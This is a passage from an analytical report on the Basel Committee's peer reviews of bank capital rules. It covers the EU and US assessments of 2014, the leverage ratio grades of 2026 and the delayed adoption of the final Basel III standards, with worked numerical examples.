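If a bank lends €190,000 against a home worth €200,000, the first €160,000 counts as €56,000 and the remaining €30,000 counts in full, for a total of €86,000. At a weight of, say, 75%, the whole loan would count as €142,500.

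The EU authorities argued that the first part of the loan was equally well protected no matter who provided the second. The assessors replied that the safety margin was supposed to be funded by the borrower or someone else, but here the bank was funding it. They also noted that the borrower's repayments reduced the riskier part first, so the capital requirement would fall faster than if the bank had made two separate loans. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Basel text did not mention splitting a loan.

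The dispute over insurers is about counting the same money twice. If a bank puts €10 million into an insurance subsidiary, the insurer needs that money to pay claims, so the bank can't also rely on it to absorb losses on loans. Basel III therefore requires banks to deduct large holdings in insurers from their capital, to the extent that they exceed a threshold. Alternatively, a bank can treat the whole group as one, provided its capital ratio is no higher than it would be with the deduction.

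EU law let supervisors waive the deduction without this condition. A bank with a waiver instead gave its holding a risk weight, as it would for other shares. Suppose the example bank also holds $4 million of an insurer's shares above the threshold. With the deduction, its capital ratio is 50 ÷ 600, or 8.3%. With a risk weight of 370%, one of the weights the EU used for shares, the ratio is 54 ÷ 614.8, or 8.8%.

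The Committee published the condition in December 2011, in a list of answers to frequently asked questions, six months after the Commission had drafted its law. The EU authorities complained that the Committee had added a new requirement without the public consultation its charter called for. The assessors acknowledged that the EU had acted in good faith but treated the answer as agreed policy, which every member had to follow.

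The measured effect depended heavily on how much of the insurers' capital the team counted. The EU rules had a separate capital test for groups that combined banks and insurers, so the team converted that test into something like a bank's capital ratio and compared it with the Basel figure. Using the capital the insurers actually had, it found that two banks, both in the same country, looked stronger than they would under Basel. The EU authorities wanted to count only the minimum the insurers needed, because a bank facing a deduction would probably move any surplus out of its insurer. On that assumption, the EU approach was stricter than Basel for every bank affected. The team refused because it had not allowed for changes in banks' behaviour anywhere else. Its refusal was consistent, but it makes this the least secure of the seven material findings.

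The remaining material deviation was small. Under the standard method for market risk, EU law halved the 8% charge on currency positions when the two currencies tended to move together, which affected only two sample banks. The potentially material deviation concerned securitisations without a credit rating, which made up about a quarter of the sample banks' securitisation holdings. Basel generally gave these a risk weight of 1,250%, which at a minimum ratio of 8% means capital equal to the whole investment, but EU law often allowed banks to hold less capital.

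### Why the grade for capital improved

The EU's grade for its definition of capital rose from materially non-compliant to largely compliant after 2012, partly because the law changed. When a bank's own credit deteriorates, its debts lose market value and it makes a profit on paper. Basel excludes such gains from capital. The 2012 draft let banks offset these gains against other instruments, and at one bank the offset came to more than 10% of its common equity. The final law limited the exception to certain mortgage bonds, and no bank in the sample was using it.

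Better evidence also helped. The first team had worried that EU law did not expressly require common equity to consist of ordinary shares. By 2014, the EBA had published a list of every type of instrument that counted as common equity. The second team reviewed the list and found only instruments that were ordinary shares in substance, apart from exceptions that Basel allows, such as state aid.

The team was also lenient about some cooperative banks, which were counting members' shares as common equity while telling buyers they could ask for their money back. The team thought this went beyond what Basel allowed and considered the amounts clearly material for two banking groups. It left the issue out of the grade, though, because the Committee had given little guidance on cooperatives and because other parts of these groups had issued ordinary shares.

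### The EU's response

The Commission responded angrily in 2012, in a reply printed in the Basel Committee's first report. It called the grading opaque and inconsistent between jurisdictions, and complained that the assessors had never explained how large an effect had to be to count as material. This last criticism still holds, since the Committee does not publish thresholds.

The Commission, the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) gave the 2014 report a much friendlier response. They praised the team's rigour and accepted most of its estimates as a fair approximation. They also said that every bank in the sample would still be well capitalised if its ratio were corrected for the deviations. That is relevant to the banks' condition, but the RCAP grades rules, and banks can run down capital that the rules do not require.

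The EU authorities admitted that the CVA exemption departed from Basel and that its effect was material, but argued that it was too early to change the law. The Committee had decided in September 2014 to revise the charge, and they wanted to see the new version first. This was a sensible reason to wait, as long as the EU acted once the new standard was ready. On government debt, they pointed out that the law already required the EBA to issue guidelines by 2018 limiting the use of standard weights. This was the only correction on the report's list of planned changes. They did not mention the small-business discount in their response.

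The Commission also issued a statement, summarised in European Sources Online's *Statement on Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment of Basel III implementation* (2014), stressing that 12 of the 14 components were compliant or largely compliant. It took this as broad confirmation of the EU's approach, and had used the same count in 2012. But the count gives a lapse in disclosure the same weight as a severe overstatement of capital, and it doesn't show that the grade for counterparty credit risk fell to the lowest level between 2012 and 2014.

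### Véron's criticism

Nicolas Véron, an economist who studies financial regulation, took the opposite view in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The United States had been graded largely compliant on the same day as the EU's review, and every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had been graded compliant. The jurisdictions reviewed by then were home to all 30 of the banks classed as globally important, so later reviews of smaller banking systems could not change the EU's position much.

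Véron blamed politics for the EU's non-compliance. In his account, the small-business discount and the CVA exemption came late in the legislative process, when politicians wanted to steer credit towards struggling countries and companies. They could have stayed compliant by limiting the contentious provisions to small and medium-sized banks, which Basel does not cover. But the EU insisted on one set of rules for all banks, and Véron suspected that the large banks had influenced this decision.

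He saw three drawbacks to the EU's departures from the Basel rules. Investors could not tell how much lower a bank's capital ratio would be under the full rules. The EU would lose influence over future standards, because members who follow the rules carry more weight when the Committee writes new ones. And other countries might cite the EU's example to excuse their own departures.

The assessment supports his first point, at least for the banks with severe or significant effects. It doesn't contradict the EU's claim that the banks were well capitalised, since a bank can be sound and still publish a capital ratio that overstates its strength. His other two points are predictions, and the report contains no evidence about them.

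Véron also wrote that the leaders of the European Parliament's main political groups attacked the Committee as lacking legitimacy and transparency. He thought this was posturing, because G20 leaders, including those of the largest EU countries, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III. But the group leaders did have a point, since the Parliament had never agreed to the standard.

Véron suggested a quicker remedy than new legislation. The ECB, which had just begun supervising the euro area's largest banks, could demand extra capital to offset the deviations. It could also publish each bank's ratio under the full Basel rules.

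### What happened to the deviations

When it published the grade, the Basel Committee (2014) welcomed the EU's commitment to move towards its standards. Véron expected later legislation to remove at least some of the worst departures from them. The EU has since overhauled the regulation twice, with CRR II in 2019 and CRR III in 2024. It adopted CRR III to bring in the final Basel III standards, except for the market risk rules, which it has postponed.

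Both left the CVA exemption in place. The Committee finished its new version of the charge in 2017 and adjusted it in 2020, without exempting companies, pension funds or governments. The EU therefore no longer had its reason for waiting when it wrote CRR III, but it kept the exemption. CRR III does require banks to report to their supervisors what the charge on the exempt contracts would be.

The discount for small businesses grew. The original law limited it to borrowers who owed the bank no more than €1.5 million. Under CRR II, the multiplier of 0.7619 applies to the first €2.5 million, and a smaller discount (0.85) applies to anything above that. Legislators brought this change forward to 2020 as pandemic relief, and CRR III kept it. Supervisors can still let banks avoid deducting their holdings in insurers.

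The Committee later moved closer to the EU's position on mortgages. Its 2017 standards let countries split home loans, with a risk weight of 20% on the part up to 55% of the property's value. The EU's 2014 method was more generous, but the principle the assessors had rejected is now an option in the Basel text. The Committee also relaxed its rule on internal ratings. A bank can now use its own ratings for one class of assets and the standard weights for another, so keeping all its government debt on the standard weights is no longer a deviation in itself.

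The assessments had the most effect on technical points. The EU dealt with several of the 2014 team's initial findings before the report was finished, often through detailed standards that the EBA could draft without reopening the main law. The CVA exemption and the small-business discount were political choices with identifiable beneficiaries. Only the legislators could reverse them, and they did not do so despite the grade of materially non-compliant.

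## The United States, graded largely compliant in 2014

On 5 December 2014, the Basel Committee graded the United States' capital rules largely compliant, one notch above the grade it published for the European Union the same day. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) gives grades for 13 components.

| Grade | US components, December 2014 |
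|---|---|
| Compliant (7) | Scope of application; transitional arrangements; capital buffers; market risk: internal models; operational risk: advanced methods; supervisory review; disclosure |
| Largely compliant (4) | Definition of capital; credit risk: standard weights; credit risk: internal ratings; counterparty credit risk |
| Materially non-compliant (2) | Securitisation; market risk: standard method |
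| Non-compliant (0) | None |

The two weakest US components were graded one notch above non-compliant. A fourteenth component, the simpler methods for operational risk, did not apply because US regulators had not adopted them.

The table covers only capital rules. The Basel Committee separately assessed US rules for globally important banks in 2016, the Liquidity Coverage Ratio in 2017, and stable funding and large exposures in 2023. Its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* page, updated in December 2025, lists no full assessment of the US capital rules after 2014. The only earlier assessment of those rules was a preliminary report in October 2012, before US regulators issued the final rules in July 2013.

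Mark Branson, then head of the Swiss financial regulator, led the 2014 team that assessed the United States. Five of its seven experts came from the European Commission or from countries then in the EU, and an American was on the team assessing the EU, so the two sides were partly grading each other. The mostly European team still gave the United States a better grade than the EU received.

### Fifteen banks out of more than a thousand

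The Basel standards are meant for "internationally active" banks, but each country can define that term. US regulators applied the full standards to "core banks", those with at least $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures on their balance sheets. Only 15 of the country's 1,162 banking groups qualified. They held about three quarters of US banking assets and 97% of foreign exposures, so the assessors graded the definition compliant.

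This choice let US regulators write lighter rules for the other banks without affecting the grade, which the EU could not do because it had insisted on one set of rules for all its banks. It also left mid-sized lenders such as Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, outside the review.

For most findings, the team had data from only nine of the 15 core banks. The US authorities chose the nine separately for each finding, based on how much of the affected business each bank did. This is a sensible way to look for the largest effects, but the team depended on the authorities to choose well.

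### A law that banned credit ratings

The securitisation grade came from a conflict between the Basel text and an American law. In a securitisation, a bank pools loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices. When borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the first losses and the senior slice takes the last. Two slices of the same pool can carry very different risks, so a single weight for mortgages would not suit both.

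The Basel text solved this with credit ratings. A bank looked up the grade a rating agency had given its slice and applied the matching risk weight. But in 2010, after heavy losses on highly rated mortgage securities, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which barred US regulators from relying on outside ratings in their rules. The regulators had agreed to the Basel text but could no longer follow it unless Congress changed the law.

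In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board also adopted principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings, so the United States was following those principles when it departed from the Basel framework on this point.

### The substitute formula

US regulators replaced the ratings with the Simplified Supervisory Formula Approach (SSFA), which works from the loans in the pool and the position of the slice. Under the US capital regulations, the bank first calculates a threshold, expressed as a share of the pool:

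threshold = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

K is the capital the loans would require if the bank held them directly, as a share of their value. W is the share of the loans that are seriously overdue or in default. Any part of a slice that would absorb losses below the threshold gets a risk weight of 1,250%, which means the bank must hold capital equal to the whole amount. The weight falls quickly for parts further above the threshold, to a minimum of 20%.

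Suppose a bank holds the senior slice of a mortgage pool, and this slice loses money only once losses exceed 10% of the pool. The mortgages have a risk weight of 50%, so K is half of 8%, or 4%. If every borrower is paying on time, the threshold is also 4%, well below the slice, which gets the minimum weight of 20%. If a fifth of the loans are seriously overdue, the threshold rises:

0.8 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 13.2%

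The bottom of the slice is now below the threshold, and the weight for the whole slice is about 136%. A missed payment raises the requirement directly, even if no rating agency has noticed it.

### Stricter on average, weaker at three banks

The team compared the two methods using estimates from the US agencies. For securitisations outside the banks' trading business, the formula was stricter on average. It increased securitisation risk-weighted assets at the nine sample banks by 14.5% and lowered their capital ratios by 0.06 percentage points. But at three of the banks it cut securitisation risk-weighted assets by more than 30%, and at one of these by 52%.

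For securitisations held for trading, the formula was more lenient even on average. It reduced risk-weighted assets for market risk by 9.1% across the sample and by 24.5% at the most affected bank. The largest effect on a capital ratio was 0.79 percentage points.

Much of the difference came from senior slices of mortgage pools. The agencies had followed securities issued in 2005 and 2006 until the beginning of 2011, and found that the formula typically required more capital than ratings did for every type of asset except these. This is probably because rating agencies downgraded many of the top-rated slices after 2009. The downgrades raised the Basel weights sharply, while the formula produced lower ones. A bank with many of these securities therefore looked stronger under the US rules.

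The assessors were also unsure that the formula would stay strict. The agencies' evidence came from loan pools assembled just before the crisis, and the formula requires more capital when many loans are overdue. For newer pools with few missed payments, it might require less capital than an approach based on ratings. The assessors wanted to check this once longer data series existed.

### Whether a good reason should count

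The US agencies accepted the securitisation finding but did not fully agree with it. They pointed out that their formula required more capital on average, that the Financial Stability Board wanted less reliance on ratings, and that the Basel Committee was preparing to adopt a similar formula. They noted that none of this had counted towards the grade.

They had a strong case, because the law addressed a weakness in the Basel text. Later the same month, the Committee published a revised securitisation standard with a formula based on the American one. A peer review can therefore give a country a poor grade for improving on a standard before other countries do.

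Since the Basel Committee first set out the RCAP method in *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment programme* (2012), a country's reasons for departing from the Basel standards have not counted in its assessment. The 2012 method allowed an exception for stricter rules that fully made up for a gap, but this would hardly have helped here, because a high requirement at one bank does not protect the creditors of another whose requirement has fallen by half.

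The programme would be hard to run any other way, since almost every country can give a reason for departing from the agreed text. If assessors had accepted the American reason, they would also have had to weigh the EU's case for its small-business discount. The drawback is that the grade measures how closely a rule follows the text, which is not always the same as how good the rule is.

The ban on ratings led to three different grades, depending largely on how much the substitute changed banks' capital requirements. US regulators also had to replace ratings in the standard weights for loans to foreign governments and banks, where they used a country risk classification from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The team did not treat the missing ratings as a deviation in themselves. It found no material difference in the results at the time and graded that component largely compliant.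 For insurance against operational losses, the Basel text required an insurer rated at least A, while the US rules required one with a probability of default of no more than 0.1%. No bank was using such insurance to reduce its capital requirement, and the team graded that component compliant.

### The expired concession on trading positions

The other materially non-compliant grade concerned the capital banks must hold against securitisations they trade, not the use of ratings. A bank can profit from rising prices by holding some securitisations and from falling prices by betting against others. Until the end of 2013, the Basel text let banks hold capital against only the side with the larger charge. After that, they had to cover both. If the charges were $5 million on one side and $3 million on the other, the requirement would rise from $5 million to $8 million.

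The US rules left out the end date, which made the concession permanent. The agencies explained that they had kept the old treatment while the Committee revised its market risk rules, because the revision seemed likely to give banks more credit for offsetting positions. The assessors again recorded the reason and graded the rule as it stood. The concession lowered risk-weighted assets for market risk by about 6% on average and 11% at most, and the assessors were concerned that the effect might grow.

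### Where the line between grades fell

Unlike the EU team, the team assessing the United States published the effects of material deviations in percentage points. The figures show roughly how large an effect had to be to lower a component to the third grade.

| Deviation | Largest effect on a capital ratio (percentage points) | Average effect | Component grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula instead of ratings, securitisations held for trading | 0.79 | 0.14 | Materially non-compliant |
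| Capital against only the larger side of trading positions | 0.24 | 0.06 | Materially non-compliant |
| Fixed weight for defaulted loans | 0.19 | Not material | Largely compliant |
| Default probabilities instead of ratings, CVA charge | 0.09 | 0.01 | Largely compliant |

The third row concerns banks that use internal ratings. Basel requires them to estimate how much more they could lose on a loan that has already defaulted, but the US rules apply a fixed weight of 100% to whatever the bank has not yet written off. The US approach was stricter than Basel for some banks and considerably more lenient for one. The last row concerns the derivatives charge from which the EU exempted many clients.

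A component with a gain of 0.19 of a point at one bank and little effect elsewhere was graded largely compliant, while one with a gain of 0.24 and a broader effect was not. These figures do not establish a precise threshold, because each component contained other deviations and the team also used its judgement. The Basel Committee says the assessors had numerical benchmarks for materiality but does not give the numbers.

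### A grade based on a proposed rule

The United States nearly had a third component graded materially non-compliant. Its rules on internal ratings set broad aims, such as accurate and suitably cautious estimates, but left out many of the detailed requirements in the Basel text. US regulators argued that their examiners enforced these details in practice. But the examiners worked from programmes that were not public, so the assessors could not count those programmes as rules.

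On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before publication, the agencies proposed a rule that would add many of the missing requirements. The Committee had extended the cut-off date to the end of that month, and the team took the proposal into account. It graded the component largely compliant and acknowledged that it would have judged it more severely without the proposal.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the method then in force, allowed assessors to consider draft rules but treated the result as preliminary until a follow-up assessment of the final rules. The Committee's list shows no follow-up assessment, only updates that the US authorities provided in 2016 and 2017. Under the current Handbook, draft rules would not count.

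Several other gaps in the rules on internal ratings were small in 2014 but could grow. For example, the US rules gave some shareholdings a risk weight of 20% or 100%, where Basel would normally require 300% or 400%. Basel allows lower weights for investments under certain government programmes, but only up to 10% of a bank's capital. The US rules had no such limit, and one bank's investments had almost reached 10%. The team classed this deviation as potentially material because the low weights gave banks a reason to buy more.

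### Why the EU's overall grade was lower

The United States was graded compliant or largely compliant on 11 of 13 components (85%) and the EU on 12 of 14 (86%), so these shares do not explain the gap between their overall grades. The difference was that the EU had a non-compliant component and the United States did not.

The United States and the EU both fell short on the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge, according to the National Law Review's *Basel Publishes Assessment Reports for the European Union and United States* (2014). In the United States, seven of the 15 core banks had no separate CVA charge because they were still in the trial period required before they could use the advanced methods. The assessors thought this went against the spirit of the Basel text, but the gap would close as each bank completed its trial, whereas the EU's exemption had no end date.

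The US rules on insurance subsidiaries had the same gap as the EU's, but it mattered less. The subsidiaries' net assets averaged less than 0.3% of their parents' risk-weighted assets, so the team did not consider the gap material. It warned that the gap could become material if a core bank bought a large insurer.

The US agencies interpreted their overall grade generously, saying it confirmed that no difference between US rules and the Basel standards could materially affect financial stability or fair competition. The grade's definition partly supports them, since the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* (2014) describes largely compliant rules as having only minor gaps with limited effects. But the assessment team also found material effects at individual banks. The overall grade is better understood as a judgement that these effects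 were limited across the whole set of rules. The agencies' promises to change some of the rules also helped their grade.

In both cases, the overall grade was one notch above the worst component grade, the most that the one-notch limit would allow. This is only weak evidence that the assessors were following the limit, which was firm by 2018 but less clearly in force in 2014. The Committee's 2012 method did not link the overall grade to the worst component. The US team, working under the 2013 revision, justified its overall grade by citing its collective judgement and the agencies' planned changes, and did not mention a limit.

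If the limit applied, both jurisdictions received the best overall grade available to them, and the EU's exemption for derivatives prevented it from matching the United States. If the EU had scored one grade higher on counterparty credit risk, it could have been rated largely compliant overall, but only if its assessors also decided that the remaining deviations had a limited effect.

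## Corrections during reviews and delays in adopting the final Basel III rules

Basel reviews have had a visible effect on technical rules but much less on whether members meet deadlines. In 2014 the EU corrected several technical gaps in its rules while its review was still under way, and US regulators proposed a rule to fill gaps in theirs less than three weeks before the US grade was published. Members agreed the final Basel III standards in December 2017, and the standards were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but by the end of September 2026 fewer than half the members had all of them in force.

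### Why countries correct rules just before the grade

A country under review has a strong reason to change a weak rule before the cut-off date, because the new rule then counts towards the grade instead of the old one.

Suppose assessors find three weak rules, which raise banks' capital ratios by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 of a percentage point. If the country corrects the first rule in time, the Committee grades it on the remaining 0.3 of a point. Another country that only ever had the other two weak rules could receive the same grade, although its banks' ratios were never raised by the extra half point.

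Published grades describe a country's rules after any corrections made during the review, so they can make the rules look better than they were when the assessors first read them. In its published reports, the Basel Committee gave the top grade to the capital rules of Japan (October 2012), Switzerland (June 2013) and China (September 2013).

The grade also doesn't reflect how long a weak rule was in force. A country could let its banks benefit from a weak rule starting in January 2023, correct it during a review in 2029 and still be graded compliant. The cut-off date gives countries a reason to correct their rules, but not to do it early.

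The timing also favours small corrections, because a regulator may be able to amend a circular or technical standard in the few weeks between the draft report and the cut-off date, but a parliament can rarely amend a law that quickly. This helps explain why the EU's corrections in 2014 were mostly technical.

Members face less pressure to correct deviations once their grades are published. From March 2015 to March 2019, the Committee published yearly updates in which assessed members reported their own progress, but it lists none after that. It also lists only two follow-up assessments: one of Japan's capital rules in December 2016, four years after the first report, and one of Mexico's liquidity rules in December 2023, more than eight years after the first. For most countries, outsiders therefore cannot easily find out whether a deviation in an old report still exists.

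### The leverage ratio grades of October 2026

The Committee published its newest grades, from the first round of leverage ratio reviews, on 13 October 2026. The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposures, and the Basel minimum is 3%. According to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland received the top grade, while Canada and the United Kingdom received the next grade down, "largely compliant".

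A country can keep a deviation and still get the top grade, as Korea did. 전 reports in *韓 은행 자본규제, 바젤위원회 평가서 최고등급 획득* that Korea was compliant on all three graded components: the definition and calculation of the ratio, the measurement of exposures, and disclosure. (The standard's fourth component probably did not apply, because Korea has no globally important banks.) The assessors found one difference from the Basel text, in the treatment of certain letters of credit, and judged its effect on the market negligible.

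A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller on a buyer's behalf. The bank has not yet paid anything, so the promise is not on its balance sheet, and the leverage rules count only a percentage of it as an exposure. Take the invented bank from the first section, with $54 million of capital and $1,000 million of assets, and give it $50 million of these letters. If the Basel text counted 20% of them and the national rule only 10% (both figures are invented), the results would be:

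Basel text: 54 ÷ 1,010 = 5.35%

National rule: 54 ÷ 1,005 = 5.37%

The bank would need far more of this business before the difference mattered.

The lower grades for the United Kingdom and Canada may be related to the treatment of banks' deposits at the central bank, although other deviations could also explain them. *The UK leverage ratio framework*, a supervisory statement by the British bank regulator, the PRA, lets banks exclude these deposits from their exposures if they match them with liabilities in the same currency and of at least the same maturity. To compensate, the UK sets its minimum leverage ratio at 3.25% instead of 3%.

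Whether the higher minimum is enough depends on how much a bank keeps at the central bank. If E is its total exposures and R is the amount it leaves out, the two requirements are:

UK requirement = 3.25% × (E − R)

Basel requirement = 3% × E

They are equal when R is about 7.7% of E. For a bank with total exposures of $1,000 million, the requirements compare as follows.

| Left out as central bank deposits ($m) | Capital needed under the UK rule ($m) | Capital needed under the Basel minimum ($m) |
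|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| 77 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 150 | 27.6 | 30.0 |

The UK rule is stricter for the first bank and weaker for the last. Assessors give no credit for extra strictness at one bank when another bank's requirement is too low.

Canada's exclusion began as a pandemic emergency measure. In April 2020, its regulator let banks leave central bank reserves and government securities out of their exposures. Finadium reported that the regulator ended the relief for securities at the end of 2021 but kept it for reserves.

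There is a respectable case for excluding central bank reserves from banks' leverage exposures. When a central bank buys bonds in a crisis, it pays with newly created reserves, which the banking system has to hold. If reserves count as exposures, they use up banks' capital when the authorities want more lending. But the exclusion is easier to defend as a temporary measure than a lasting one. India's new leverage rules, which follow the Basel text, allow its central bank to exempt reserves only temporarily.

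The United Kingdom has had three grades of its own since leaving the EU, all of them largely compliant. The Basel Committee published the two earlier ones, for stable funding and large exposures, in December 2025. The Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* (2026) shows that the Bank was already looking at how its leverage requirement works before the latest grade, so a later change to the requirement would not necessarily be a response to the review.

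### Do the changes affect banks?

Scholars of financial regulation use the term "mock compliance" for adopting an international standard on paper but not applying it in practice. The RCAP can miss this because its assessors read the rules but do not check banks. There is obvious reason to suspect mock compliance when a country corrects its rules a few weeks before the cut-off date. Banks' reactions offer some evidence of whether new rules have any practical effect.

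On 23 October 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued new leverage rules to match the 2017 Basel standard, according to Business Standard's *RBI revises bank leverage ratio norms, new framework effective April 2027* (2026). From 1 April 2027, the rules require a leverage ratio of at least 4% at banks important to the Indian financial system and 3.5% at others. Banks had asked for more time and for permission to calculate their derivative exposures in line with the risk-weighted rules. The central bank refused both requests, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. On the second, it replied that collateral could not reduce exposures under the leverage ratio. The request for more time suggests that banks expected to have to follow the rules.

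It is harder to say whether the peer review prompted these rules. The Committee plans to publish its report on India's leverage ratio in the last quarter of 2027, and an assessment now takes about a year, so the new rules came out just as the work was due to begin. A country preparing for a review would act at about this time. But India's minimums are higher than Basel's, which suggests that its central bank also had its own reasons for wanting a strong rule.

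Türkiye's regulator had let banks use temporary relief when calculating risk-weighted assets, and it withdrew several of these measures in early 2026. Banks' capital ratios then fell, according to a report by the rating agency Fitch, summarised in Trend's *Fitch reveals Basel III rollout progress in Türkiye, Georgia, Kazakhstan*. High interest rates also pushed down the ratios, so the withdrawal does not explain the whole fall. The Committee will not report on Türkiye's risk-weighted assets until 2030, so its review is unlikely to have been the main reason for the withdrawal.

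Investors may give countries a stronger reason to comply than the grades do. 황 (2026), in *‘바젤 모범생’ 한국, 최고등급 평가…경쟁력 강화와 해외 신뢰 사이*, reports that the Korean authorities dropped a plan to loosen Basel requirements for a state-run lender after the lender objected, fearing that foreign investors would be less willing to fund it. This is a single case, and 황 does not name the lender. Still, the lender turned down looser requirements, which banks usually ask for. Other Korean banks say that capital rules limit their lending and investment, and many officials think they have a point.

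If investors want banks to follow Basel, the RCAP could have an indirect effect by publishing grades so that investors don't have to compare the rules themselves. The Korean lender's fear does not establish this effect, because foreign investors could have been relying on the country's general reputation.

Georgia offers a rough comparison because it is not a Committee member and faces no RCAP assessment. Fitch considers its rules already largely aligned with Basel III principles, while Türkiye, a member, is still preparing to apply the final standards, which Fitch expects it to start doing in 2027. A country can therefore adopt much of Basel III without the prospect of a grade. Georgia might still fall short in an RCAP assessment, which compares rules line by line and is much more demanding than a rating agency's general judgement.

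### Slow adoption of the final standards

The final Basel III standards limit the use of banks' own models, revise the standard risk weights and introduce the output floor. The Committee's oversight body endorsed them in December 2017 and added changes to the market risk rules in January 2019. They were to take effect on 1 January 2022, with a five-year transition for the output floor. The Committee moved the start to 2023 in response to the pandemic, according to *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026), a survey of bank regulation by the law firm A&O Shearman.

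The pandemic therefore explains one year of official delay, but members have since delayed adoption by several more years. The table, based on Basel Committee updates, shows the share of members in which each standard was in force.

| Standard | End of September 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | About 80% | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
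| Market risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

By the end of September 2026, three quarters of members had published rules for all the final standards, but only 47% had all of them in force. The Committee appears to count the EU as one member here, for a total of 19, because 9 out of 19 is 47% and no whole number out of 27 jurisdictions gives that figure. On that count, about 14 members had published rules for all the standards and about five had not.

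Progress over the last year was slow. Three members published additional final standards, and the market risk rules took effect in only one more. In May 2025 about 70% of members had implemented the standards or were about to. By March 2026 the share was about 75%, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). Because there are so few sets of rules, that increase represents only one more member.

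The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027. Almost all members have announced that banks must apply the standards by April 2027 or earlier. These dates are the members' own plans, and the EU and the United Kingdom have both moved announced dates before.

Even so, about 85% of members have put the output floor and the revised rules on credit risk into force, although nothing legally obliges them to. The RCAP does not account for all of this. The governors who oversee the Committee have pressed for adoption for years, members helped write the standards, and some would have wanted similar rules anyway. No comparable group of members has gone without reviews, so the RCAP's own contribution remains unknown.

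### Waiting for one another

The longest delays concern market risk, the risk of losses on securities and derivatives that banks trade. Large banks from London, New York, Paris and Frankfurt compete for trading business, so a stricter rule in one place can push customers towards banks from another.

Suppose a new rule raises the risk-weighted assets for a trading portfolio from $100 million to $130 million. At a minimum ratio of 8%, the bank needs $10.4 million of capital instead of $8 million. If its owners expect a return of 10% a year, the extra $2.4 million costs the bank $240,000 a year. A competitor in a country that has not adopted the rule can charge customers less and earn the same return.

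The British authorities published rules they called near-final in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they postponed the start from January 2026 to January 2027 because they wanted to know what the United States would do. By February 2026, A&O Shearman expected the market risk rules not to start until January 2028.

The EU has applied most of the final standards since January 2025 but has twice postponed the market risk rules, first to 2026 and then to 2027. The European Commission said it wanted to stay aligned with other major jurisdictions and protect fair competition for European banks. In November 2025 it began consulting on further relief, which could include changes that other jurisdictions had already proposed. EU banks still calculate their market risk requirements by the old method, but they already use the new standard method when they calculate the output floor.

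In the United States, the banking industry strongly opposed the first proposal. The agencies were expected to publish a revised version in the third quarter of 2024, but the presidential election and change of administration delayed it further. They made new proposals in 2026. Eric Cloutier, a partner at an accounting firm, says in Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* that these bring US rules closer to the Basel standard by removing requirements that went beyond it. He adds that differences remain, including on market risk and the output floor.

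Bringing US rules closer to Basel in this way will not improve the country's grade, because rules stricter than Basel's already count as compliant. The grade will depend on whether any remaining difference makes US rules weaker than the Basel text.

Each delay has given the other authorities a reason to wait. The British authorities were waiting for American plans, and the Commission was watching its competitors. Wilkes (2026) reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* that in September 2026 the PRA was struggling to match the Federal Reserve's changes to the rules on banks' market risk models. Market risk experts told Wilkes that the differences in the American rules were each minor but together gave banks more reason to use their own models.

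The authorities' caution is understandable. If the EU had kept to its original date, its banks would have borne the cost of the new rules while their American competitors did not, and the EU might have had to rewrite its rules once the American version appeared. But an agreed date is meant to let countries adopt the rules together. The RCAP could not protect a country that adopted them first, because the Committee was not due to grade other countries' rules for years.

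### Who could receive the default grade

Members that have not published all their final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will receive the default non-compliant grade.

The default grade depends on when a jurisdiction publishes its final rules, so it does little to discourage delays in applying them, such as the EU's. The EU published its rules, including those on market risk, in June 2024 and can postpone their start without receiving the default grade. The United Kingdom can also avoid it by publishing final rules in time, even if some apply later.

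The United States is the largest member for which the deadline could matter. Its agencies would have to turn the 2026 proposals into final rules by the end of 2027. They have missed their own expected dates before, but they would have more than a year after the proposals to finish. Türkiye would also need to publish any missing rules by then, and it should meet the deadline if Fitch is right that the country will start applying the standards in 2027.

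A member that publishes its rules on time but applies them late may still fall short on the output floor. Under the Basel timetable, the floor reaches its full level of 72.5% on 1 January 2028, at the end of a five-year transition. In the EU and the United Kingdom, the transition is due to end two years later, on 1 January 2030. Assessors measure the effect of extra transition time as of 1 January 2028, so they should find both floors too low.

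An example bank has capital of 50. Its risk-weighted assets are 400 under its own models and 650 under the standard approaches. The comparison below assumes that the national floor is still 65% on that day.

| Floor | Figure the bank must use | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (national transition) | 423 | 11.8% |
| 72.5% (Basel text) | 471 | 10.6% |

The difference of 1.2 percentage points is larger than any effect on a capital ratio that the 2014 team published for the United States. It would disappear by 2030, and the assessors would have to make that clear in their report. It would also affect only banks whose models give much lower figures than the standard approaches.

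### Grades eleven years after the agreement

The Committee will not grade the EU's and the United States' rules on risk-weighted assets until the second quarter of 2029, about eleven and a half years after the December 2017 agreement and more than six years after the standards were due to take effect. In the first round, it graded both jurisdictions within three years of starting the RCAP.

The dates below come from the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025).

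| Report on risk-weighted assets due | Members | Approximate years since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | Hong Kong | 9 |
| Q4 2027 | Japan, Korea, Singapore | 10 |
| Q2 2028 | Saudi Arabia | 10½ |
| Q4 2028 | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom | 11 |
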